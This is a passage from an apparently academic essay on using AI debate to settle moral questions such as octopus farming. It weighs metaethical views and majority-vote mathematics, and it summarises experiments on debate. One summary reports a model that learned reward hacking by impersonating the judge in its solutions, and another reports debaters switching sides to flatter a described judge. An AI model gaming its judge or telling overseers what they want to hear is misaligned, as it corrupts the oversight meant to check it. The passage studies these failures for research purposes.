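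The explanation could be mistaken. Debaters might leave judges misinformed about suffering, or judges might respond to something else, such as how attractive the animal is. Researchers can investigate both possibilities. The claim that wrongness depends on suffering is a moral one, and Sinclair and Chamberlain accept that later moral thinking might overturn it.

### Whether the explanation is circular

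The designer assumes a moral truth in explaining why debate gives true moral verdicts. Sinclair and Chamberlain reply that any explanation of why a kind of belief is reliable must rely on some beliefs of that kind. For example, scientists explain why people's beliefs about the physical world are mostly true by describing eyes and nerves, and so rely on other beliefs about the physical world.

The parallel holds in part. Scientists who rely on their eyes can still discover ways in which eyes are unreliable, such as blind spots and visual illusions. Similarly, a researcher who assumes that wrongness depends on suffering could discover that judges condemn farming octopuses but not fish, even when the debaters show that both suffer. The assumption isn't empty, because it can lead to results the researcher doesn't welcome.

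But this kind of result can't refute the assumption, and Judge 2 can instead assume that farming an animal is acceptable when enough people enjoy eating it, that debate makes judges aware of how many do, and that judges respond accordingly. This explains the truth of Judge 2's verdict in the same way that the designer explained the truth of Judge 1's. People who disagree about eyesight can usually settle whether there is a cup on the table by reaching for it, but the two judges have no similar way to check their verdicts.

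So the circle is harmless when someone who already thinks suffering is decisive wants to understand why debate works or where it fails, but harmful when a designer uses the explanation to persuade Judge 2 or an undecided customer. It would be worse if the designer had come to believe that suffering is decisive because of a debate's verdict, since she would then be relying on debate to show that debate is reliable. She would do better to argue for her moral premise separately and state it next to any claim about reliability.

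### Debunking as a move in the debate

Debaters can also use arguments like Street's on the judge. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, study how such arguments bear on giving AI systems appropriate values. They illustrate debunking with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they believe this only because they took a pill designed to make them believe it. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that evolutionary explanations undermine particular values in this way, such as the tendency to favour our own species, which may be a by-product of tribal loyalty.

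The first debater could try this on Judge 2, who gives little weight to an octopus's pain. The second could answer that Judge 1's sympathy evolved to protect human infants and extends to octopuses only by accident. Both accounts might be true, but they would discredit one judge and not the other only if some origins were worse than others, and the debaters would have to argue about that in moral terms. Judges may be swayed anyway. Dale and Saad worry that an AI system trained to accept good debunking arguments might come to accept bad ones too, and abandon its concern for friends and family because that also comes from tribal loyalty. They recommend designs that err towards changing values too little and let people correct the mistakes later.

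Dale and Saad also doubt that anyone can avoid the problem by making morality depend on attitudes. On one such view, the right answer is whatever people would accept if they were fully informed and had reflected, which is close to the standard Irving and Askell proposed for debate. Someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief after learning how evolution produced it, and the belief's history would then bear on whether it is true. Dale and Saad say that quasi-realists face a similar challenge, because they try to vindicate ordinary talk of objective moral truth. Sinclair and Chamberlain's explanation partly meets this challenge, since people can have evolved to care about pain and also be right to care about it.

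If a judge's attitude changes between two points in a debate, a researcher can read what the debaters said in between. This is an advantage of debate, since nobody can watch an attitude evolve.

### Had octopus farming been permissible

One way to ask whether a method tracks the truth is to ask what it would have said if the truth had been different. Faraci (2019), in *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*, calls this condition sensitivity. Another condition, safety, concerns whether the method also gets the truth in similar situations. To be sensitive, the octopus debate would have to satisfy this conditional:

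Had octopus farming been permissible, the debate would have said so

We can read this as a claim that octopus farming might have been permissible if the facts had been different and octopuses had felt nothing. Researchers could test this by inventing a species that is like an octopus except that it can't feel pain, and holding a debate about farming it. If Judge 1 accepted the farming, that would be evidence that the original verdict depended on suffering. If Judge 1 still condemned it, something else influenced the verdict, perhaps disgust at eating a clever animal.

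Judge 2 would accept farming either species. By Judge 1's standards, this shows that Judge 2 is insensitive to what matters. Judge 2 could reply that the researchers changed the wrong fact and should have asked about an animal nobody much enjoys eating. This is a real test, but the researchers need a moral view to decide which facts to change.

The conditional is much harder to understand if we keep every fact about octopuses, farms and diners the same and change only the moral truth. On Gibbard's model, a moral claim depends on a world *w* and a norm *n*. If *n* forbids octopus farming, then to suppose that the farming is permissible although the facts are the same, we have to switch to a norm *n*′ that allows it:

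⟨w, n⟩ → ⟨w, n′⟩

The judge's verdict is one of the facts in *w*, so the debate still condemns octopus farming and the conditional is false. But it would be false for every method, since no method can give a different answer in the same world. An expressivist who makes the switch is judging the actual debate by a norm they reject. They haven't described a situation in which the debate might have gone differently, so they can't use the conditional to assess how good debate is.

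Realists have trouble with this reading too. Most of them think that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If octopus farming is wrong, it can't be permissible in a situation where all the other facts are the same. Golub uses this point to argue that basic moral beliefs are sensitive, because if reciprocity is valuable, there is no nearby situation in which people value it but it isn't valuable. The argument is fair, but it makes the sensitivity test very easy to pass. If a coin toss had come out against octopus farming, its result would be sensitive in the same way.

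Mathematics is similar. The number 91 is 7 × 13, so there is no possible situation in which it is prime. *Ethics and Mathematics* examines the claim that the reliability challenge, which philosophers increasingly consider the most serious challenge to moral realism, is equally compelling against realism about mathematics. Yet few people would refuse to rely on a debate about whether 91 is prime. The honest debater can multiply 7 by 13 in front of the judge, and researchers can try other numbers, such as 97, which is prime, to see whether the verdict changes when it should. They could likewise try other animals in the moral debate, but they would need to know the right answer for each one.

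Researchers could more easily find out whether a verdict is stable, by repeating the octopus debate with new debaters and judges. If 40 per cent of the judges responded like Judge 2, even people who agree with Judge 1 should admit that they were lucky to get that judge. If nearly all the judges condemned octopus farming, people who agree would call the verdict safe as well as true, while people who disagree would conclude that debate reliably gets this question wrong.

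### Wright's tests

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright avoids arguing over the word "true" by allowing that moral claims can be true in an undemanding sense. He then asks what further features a subject has. Some features would justify thinking that people's opinions about the subject represent something independent of them.

The most important of these for debate is what Wright calls cognitive command. A subject has it if we can know in advance that whenever two people disagree, at least one has made a cognitive error, such as overlooking evidence or reasoning badly. Wright allows exceptions when the question is vague or when people differ in how much evidence they require. The idea comes from devices that represent things, such as cameras. If two cameras take different pictures of the same scene, either the conditions were different or one of the cameras isn't working properly.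 With a joke, however, one person can laugh and another not, though both heard and understood it perfectly.

Judge 1 and Judge 2 read the same debate, so we would naturally look for a fault in one of them. They might have brought different information to it. Perhaps Judge 1 once kept an octopus, and the researchers could tell Judge 2 about that. One judge might have been tired and could reread the debate after a night's sleep. Neither need have reasoned badly, since both judges' norms are consistent. They might both be 70 per cent sure that octopus farming is wrong but differ in how sure they need to be before they condemn something, which would fall under Wright's exceptions.

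Suppose the researchers check all of this and the judges still disagree. A realist can say that Judge 2 has failed to see that suffering matters more than taste, and that this failure is a cognitive error. But if having the wrong opinion is enough to count as a cognitive error, jokes pass the test too, since we could say that people who don't laugh have failed to see what is funny. The realist has to identify the error without just repeating the moral disagreement. Some realists think that people have a special ability to recognise moral truths, and they could say that Judge 2's ability isn't working. They would then need a way to check that ability without relying on Judge 2's verdicts.

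Every such disagreement may involve an error, but cognitive command requires showing this in advance, which nobody seems able to do. At least one of two classifiers needs fixing if they give different answers about the same pixels. When judges disagree about octopus farming, however, designers should look for ordinary errors first, and if they find none, they have no further reason to think that either judge is defective.

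Another of Wright's tests is how much a kind of fact can explain besides people's opinions about it. The wetness of some rocks explains why a walker thinks they are wet, but also why she slips on them and why lichen grows there. An octopus's pain can explain why it guards a wound. The wrongness of octopus farming seems to explain much less. It might help explain why people protest and why a farm closes, but only because people first came to think the farming was wrong. Realists who identify wrongness with a natural property, as chemists identify water with H₂O, can say that it explains more. Street counts them as a separate kind of realist for this reason.

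Wright also describes a property, *superassertibility*, that debate might aim for instead. A claim is superassertible if some justification for it would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information. Such a claim is much like a verdict that no extension of the debate could overturn, and Wright thinks that in some subjects truth may amount to no more than superassertibility. But a justification has to satisfy someone's standards. If the case against octopus farming would always satisfy Judge 1, and the case for it would always satisfy Judge 2, each judge would have a lasting justification by their own standards. The two claims contradict each other, so they can't both be true.

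### Majorities of judges

A designer who distrusts individual judges might use several and go with the majority. In 1785, the mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a result that seems to support this. Suppose an odd number of judges, *n*, vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k greater than n/2

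Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. With three judges who are each right with probability 0.7, either all three must be right or exactly two:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With 11 judges the figure is 0.922, and it approaches 1 as the number grows.

The theorem takes the 0.7 as given. If it comes from Judge 1's moral outlook, someone with exactly the opposite outlook who looks at the same votes will count each judge as right with probability 0.3. Completely opposite outlooks are rare, so the last column of the table shows a milder rival, who disagrees with Judge 1 about the right answer to one question in five.

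| Judges | By the designer's standard | By the opposite standard | By a standard that differs on one question in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.216 | 0.670 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.078 | 0.753 |

Adding judges improves the verdicts by the designer's standard but worsens them by the opposite standard. The verdicts also improve by the milder rival's standard, but their reliability can never exceed 80 per cent, because large majorities will almost always be wrong on the questions where this rival and the designer differ. Anyone who says that debate with 11 judges is 92 per cent reliable on moral questions is therefore taking a moral position.

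The designer can't avoid this by measuring how often the judges agree. Two independent judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

p² + (1 − p)²

The agreement rate is 0.58 whether *p* is 0.7 or 0.3. From that rate alone, she could work out that the judges are right either 70 or 30 per cent of the time, but not which.

Independence is also a problem, because the judges hear the same speeches. Suppose a trick fools every judge in one debate in five, and each judge is right 87.5 per cent of the time in the others. Each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a majority can be right at most 80 per cent of the time, however many judges there are. The designer could give each judge a different debate on the same question, though debaters who trained together may have learned the same tricks.

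Dale and Saad face a similar choice in their own proposal, a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that acts only when most or all of its members agree. A toy version has three copies of GPT-4, fine-tuned to argue as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. If the members debate before they vote, people may find their decisions easier to follow, but the members may also collude or talk each other into the same mistake. Dale and Saad therefore suggest that the members could reason and vote separately. They want the parliament to do nothing when its members disagree, because they think a delay is usually less dangerous than a wrong action, although they mention combat and driving as exceptions. If a farm is already open, doing nothing leaves it open, as Judge 2 wanted.

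### Whether a realist is better placed

A realist will say that only one column of the table can show how reliable the judges really are, because at most one of the standards is correct. An expressivist can say this too, but the realist means that something independent of everyone's attitudes makes a standard correct. That gives the claim that debate tracks moral truth a more definite meaning, but the realist still has to decide which column to use. To measure how often judges are right, realists need a list of questions with the right answers, and they have to use their own moral judgement to write it.

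Realists who identify wrongness with a natural property seem to have the best chance of doing more to check debate. If being wrong consists in causing needless suffering, scientists can measure suffering and check the verdicts against it, but the judges disagree about whether the suffering is needless when people enjoy the food. Critics also say that on such views conflicting moral judgements can both be true, because "wrong" might refer to one property when Judge 1 uses it and another when Judge 2 does. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that these realists can answer this objection by borrowing the quasi-realists' moves, and suggests that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. A realist who takes this advice can hardly claim to have a better way of checking debate than a quasi-realist has.

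Non-naturalists such as Enoch can't explain the verdicts by the influence of moral facts. Ronald Dworkin and T. M. Scanlon, as Golub notes, reply that morality has its own standards of evidence and shouldn't have to meet those of physics. That may be right, but the designer would still have to rely on moral argument, as she would if she accepted quasi-realism.

Realists and expressivists could still work together and run the same trials to measure how often debate gives the right verdict, assuming it is wrong to make any animal suffer for a taste. Judge 2 could accept the results without accepting that moral principle, and could ask for another set of trials based on a different one.

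## What experiments on moral debates show, and what can be tested without an answer key

Researchers who test debate nearly always use questions with undisputed answers, which lets them count how often the judge is right. They can't do this for a moral question about octopus farming without first taking a side. Three studies from 2026 show what researchers learn from having the answers and how much of it they would miss without them.

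### Evidence from questions with known answers

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one AI system solve a programming or logic problem and a second system, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker system then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, compared with letting the first system defend its solution unopposed. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

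Both conditions are hard to apply to the octopus debate. A researcher would need the correct moral answers to find out whether a critic recognises them better than Judge 1 does. Judge 2 can check the claim that enjoyment counts for more, but only against other things Judge 2 values. Elasky and colleagues present the idea that their findings extend to less checkable subjects as a hypothesis for further work.

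Debate may also help when developers use a judge's verdicts to train a system. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the first model was trained alone, it learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained remarks in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and then held up. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. But the researchers had to limit the critic's word count, because without a limit the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length.

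Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ for value judgements, since a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. The researchers knew the model was fooling the judge because they could see its accuracy falling. In a moral debate, though, the designer would see only the rising reward, which could also mean the debaters were making better arguments. She could still look for impersonation and invented quotations, which count as cheating whatever the answer is.

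The third study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), compared human and AI judges. Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the people began with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. Questioning a single AI expert, which argued for one answer, didn't help (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). Groups that weighted each person's vote by confidence did best, at 65.3 per cent.

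Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The human result is encouraging, but people were still wrong in more than two out of five cases, and the result concerns mistakes that everyone agrees are mistakes.

### Debates about what to do

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on subjective questions, most of them moral. One question is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction, and another is whether a court judge should accept a bribe.

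The researchers asked four models each of 300 questions five times, then reworded the questions and asked again. They kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs. They admit that this is a weak way to measure belief. Many of the questions were about what the model would do, so Gibbard might call the answers plans. Each pair of models then debated, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged all the debates.

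In some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own answer. For example, a model that put duty before retribution might read that the judge was vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that such a judge would favour, but rarely abandoned their own answers when they had no description (p < 0.0001 for the difference). This counts against the hope of Irving and colleagues, who want debaters to choose their own answers, that both will choose the truth. But the instructions told the models to convince the judge, so the models that switched sides were partly following instructions.

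The descriptions were fictional. The actual judge had no assigned character and had instructions to be objective, so the debaters sometimes appealed to prejudices it didn't have.

Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

| Debater | Rating when both speak at once | Rating when they take turns |
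|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

The 199-point gap between GPT-o3 and Gemini in the first column means that GPT-o3 should win about 76 per cent of their debates. The researchers then rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its own answer and debates in which it argued against it. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own answers. In turn-taking debates, Claude was about as persuasive as GPT-o3 when each defended its own answer, but Claude's overall rating was much lower because it did badly when arguing against its own view.

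Carro and colleagues take this to support the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Another explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. Many of the questions are lopsided, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. If the judge and the debaters all object to that, a debater defending its own answer is also defending the judge's.

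The judge's verdicts fit this explanation. In turn-taking debates it gave 12 verdicts on each question, and on average 85.9 per cent of them favoured the same answer, whoever was arguing for it. If the judge had tossed a coin each time, the average would be about 61 per cent. The researchers conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. To separate the two explanations, they would need questions on which the debater and the judge initially disagree.

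The researchers also asked GPT-5-chat to compare arguments it had made for and against its own answer. It tended to rate the arguments against its answer as more relevant, clearer and better supported (p < 0.0001 for each). It also judged them slightly more aggressive. When it had to pick the less attacking argument of a pair, it chose the one against its answer 46.4 per cent of the time.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, although they doubt that this applies to AI systems as it does to people. The result is less surprising if the judge already favoured one side. A plain argument may then be enough for that side, while a better argument for the other side still fails, which should worry anyone who hopes that the better case will win.

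Speaking second also helped. Each pair of models held 290 turn-taking debates. If speaking second gave no advantage, the second speaker would win about 145 of them and would rarely win more than 162 by luck. The second speaker did significantly better than chance in every pairing except GPT-o3 against Gemini. The second speaker gives the last speech, which can answer everything the first has said and goes unanswered.

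### Models that try to agree

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025, revised 2026), Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied discussions without a judge. They took 1,000 everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those that had divided commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed the quarrels in pairs for up to four rounds, stopping when they agreed on who was to blame. The researchers told the models to find the correct verdict and to change their minds if necessary, but not just for the sake of agreement.

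When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict.

| Pair | Dilemmas on which each model changed its first verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 seemed much less stubborn when the models took turns. If Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it immediately on nearly 90 per cent of the dilemmas. If GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed immediately on only about 40 per cent. When they answered independently, they agreed on 66 per cent. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that hearing another model give a verdict in the same round made GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same verdict about nine times higher, but made almost no difference to Claude's.

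These discussions have no winner or loser, so they provide little evidence about whether a judged debate works. They are closer to the conversations in which, according to Gibbard, people coordinate their norms. When two models disagreed at first but later agreed, the overlap between the values they cited grew by 30 to 60 per cent, compared with only 6 to 17 per cent when they failed to agree. But speaking order influenced which verdict they reached. In three-way discussions where GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, GPT-4.1 steered the group towards clearing the person who had posted the dilemma in more than 70 per cent of cases. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. If speaking order determines which norm the models settle on, their coordination is arbitrary, much like that of people who toss a coin.

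Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each discussion only once and say that newer models have already surpassed the ones they tested. The debaters in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so later models may behave differently. The same model can seem immovable or compliant depending on the format, and that finding is more likely to last.

### Who can write the answer key

Scoring these discussions against the majority of Reddit commenters is open to an objection that LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) raise in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* about a similar use of the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The answers show what people say a car should do, but it doesn't follow that a car ought to do what most of them say. LaCroix and Luccioni also point out that philosophers design many moral dilemmas to have no right answer,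 so a system can't be tested on whether it gets them right.

Their main argument applies to any moral answer key:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth to compare a system's answers with.
2. Moral questions have a ground truth only if moral realism is true.
3. Whether moral realism is true is a matter of dispute.
4. So researchers who use a moral benchmark are taking a disputed theory for granted.

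LaCroix and Luccioni say that nobody can benchmark ethics if moral realism is false. They think current methods would fail even if it is true, because a system will eventually meet rare situations that its training didn't cover. They don't try to settle whether realism is true.

A quasi-realist would reject the second step, because a researcher who thinks accepting a bribe is wrong can call that answer true in the minimal sense and put it in an answer key. The key will be no better than her moral views, and Judge 2 could write another key with the opposite answer about octopuses.

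This reply succeeds against the claim that moral benchmarks are impossible, but it concedes much to LaCroix and Luccioni, who recommend talking about values instead of ethics because people then have to say whose values they mean. A quasi-realist or a realist can publish an answer key under her own name and argue for each answer, though the realist hopes her answers describe something that doesn't depend on her. An emotivist can use a key too, but will say that the score measures how often judges end up sharing the attitudes of the key's author.

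The researcher could avoid most disputes over the answer key by including only questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Judge 1 and Judge 2 would both mark down a debate that ended in a verdict that bribery is acceptable. Such a key could catch a debate that goes badly wrong, but people want help with the questions it leaves out. A debate might do well on bribery because the judges need no persuading, which would be little evidence of how well debate works on a disputed question about octopuses.

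### Changing the order or the debaters

Some tests don't need a key. The simplest is to repeat a debate and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right, and a judge chooses one of them in 10 debates out of 12. If that answer is right, two verdicts are wrong, and if it isn't, ten are. More generally, let *m* be the average share of verdicts that go to whichever answer wins more often on each question. Then

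1 − m ≤ share of correct verdicts ≤ m

In the turn-taking debates that Carro and colleagues ran, *m* was 0.859. If none of the dilemmas had two acceptable answers, at least 14.1 per cent of the verdicts, or about one in seven, were wrong. We can work this out without knowing which ones. But the share of correct verdicts could also be as low as 14.1 per cent, so the judge may have been wrong most of the time. A judge who never changes a verdict has an *m* of 1, which is compatible with any level of accuracy.

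Swapping the speaking order tests whether it influences the verdict. If the judge rules that octopus farming is wrong when its critic speaks last and acceptable when its defender does, a realist will say that one of the verdicts is mistaken. A quasi-realist can say so too, because hardly anyone thinks that what people may do to octopuses depends on who speaks last. An emotivist will say that neither moral verdict is false, but that the judge has no settled attitude for the debate to report. If the verdict stays the same after the swap, all three can rule out this unwanted influence. They can't rule out prejudice, since a judge who ignores both speakers will also pass.

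Irving and colleagues expected that speaking order might give one debater an advantage, and they suggested remedies. The debaters could speak simultaneously, or the judge could hear two debates with the order reversed and decide who did better overall. The disadvantaged speaker could also start with extra points, as in the board game Go. Irving and colleagues also proposed asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every speech still changes the judge's mind near the end, the debate isn't working, because the winner depends on where it stops.

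Having the debaters swap sides tests the effect of skill. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, GPT-o3 argued both sides of each question and beat Gemini 80 per cent of the time, so skill clearly mattered. This doesn't refute debate, because its designers assume that the two debaters are about equally strong, but it suggests how much an accidental mismatch could matter.

If the winning answer changes when the stronger debater argues the other side, a realist will conclude that at least one verdict is mistaken and that such mismatches make the method unreliable. A quasi-realist who opposes octopus farming will agree, and may add that Judge 2 needed a strong advocate to see what was wrong with the farming. A quasi-realist who accepts the farming will say that the strong advocate misled Judge 2. An emotivist learns how much a debater's skill can influence a judge. If the same answer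 wins both times, the emotivist can say that the judge's attitude resists skilled persuasion. The realist and the quasi-realist will still want to know whether it resists because of good reasons.

### Changing a fact

Researchers can invent a painless species, and they can also change two features of the animal separately and compare the effects. Each figure in this hypothetical example is the percentage of judges who condemn the farming.

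| | Attractive animal | Ugly animal |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain | 80 | 60 |
| Feels no pain | 45 | 25 |

Pain raises condemnation by 35 points and good looks raise it by 20. Realists and quasi-realists who think that suffering matters and looks don't will call the first effect a success and the second an error. Someone who thinks beauty deserves protection will judge the second effect differently.

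Emotivists may learn more from this test than from any other. If a judge stops condemning the farming when told the animal feels nothing, the judge's attitude rests on a belief about what the animal feels, and zoologists could help to settle a disagreement about it. If the judge still condemns the farming, more research on pain is unlikely to help. The researchers can also show judges the table and ask whether they want looks to count. Many would probably say no, and the 20 points would then be a fault by their own standards.

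### Asking again, and asking someone else

A verdict may also change because the judge has had time to think or has forgotten the debate. The effects of AI persuasion can fade within months, so researchers should expect some verdicts not to last. To tell the two explanations apart, they can ask the judge again after a month, then let the judge reread the debate and ask a third time.

A lapse on its own shows a realist little. Someone who forgets that 91 is 7 × 13 may go back to thinking it is prime, but they were right when they said it wasn't. It is more worrying if the judge rereads the debate and no longer finds it convincing. A quasi-realist will ask which of the judge's two states of mind was better, and may side with the earlier judge, who had the facts fresh in mind, or the later one, who had had more time to reflect. An emotivist who wanted a lasting change in attitude will count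 any lapse as a failure. A lasting verdict gives this emotivist what they wanted, but it doesn't settle the matter for the realist or the quasi-realist, because people can stay mistaken all their lives.

The most ambitious test compares judges who start with different values. Suppose two such judges read the same debates separately and end up agreeing. A realist may take this as some evidence that both have noticed the same moral fact. A quasi-realist will welcome the agreement if she shares their conclusion and look for a way the debates misled them if she doesn't. An emotivist will say that a disagreement in attitude has ended. If the judges still disagree, the realist will look for a mistake by one of them, the quasi-realist will take a side, and the emotivist may conclude that they have run out of relevant facts.

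The 2026 experiment shows that agreement can be misleading. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges true beliefs about a topic and others false ones, then put them in panels of three. Debate raised the accuracy of the well-informed judges from 91.2 to 97.1 per cent and lowered that of the misinformed judges from 10.9 to 3.9 per cent. When the judges then discussed the question with each other, the gap between the groups narrowed, with accuracy at 84.7 and 15.3 per cent.

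The judges mostly conformed to the majority during discussion. When they didn't have to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1 per cent of the time, against 8.2 per cent for those in the majority. The researchers had an answer key, so they could tell that well-informed judges were giving up correct answers. In a moral debate, they would have seen only that the two groups were starting to agree, which looks like progress. Judges in a moral experiment should therefore give their verdicts before they talk to each other.

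Researchers could use factual questions to find out which of these tests are worth running. In the 2026 experiment, for example, people who judged debates got 61.3 per cent of all answers right, and 74 per cent of those they gave with at least 75 per cent confidence. Confidence was therefore a useful sign of correctness there. A realist might expect the same in moral debates, but would need an argument for this. A quasi-realist could check whether confident judges tend to give the answers she accepts. For an emotivist, moral confidence can't be a sign of correctness.

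### The bias test

Irving and colleagues proposed experiments with biased judges. Researchers would pick a subject on which people tend to give biased answers when they judge alone, then see whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one statement to two or three.

Researchers can detect some biases without an answer key. They could tell one group of judges that 90 of every 100 octopuses survive the journey to market and another group that 10 of every 100 die. These are the same facts, so if 30 per cent of the first group condemn the farm and 50 per cent of the second do, the wording has influenced some verdicts. But if researchers call it a bias to care less about octopuses than about dogs, Judge 2 will object that they have assumed the answer.

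Realists and quasi-realists can agree that some of those verdicts are mistaken, whichever answer is right. Emotivists can't say that, but they can point out that few judges would want their attitude to depend on the wording. If the gap falls from 20 points to 5 when a second debater can reply, debate has removed most of the wording's influence. If it stays at 20 or grows, all three have a reason not to rely on debate for questions like this one.

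A debate could also close the gap by pushing everyone to the same verdict regardless of the facts, so the researchers should include a third group, who hear that 60 of every 100 octopuses die. If debate works well, the first two groups should move closer together while the third continues to condemn the farm more often. Judge 2 might accept even this as a fair test, since someone who thinks enjoyment can outweigh suffering can still think the amount of suffering matters.
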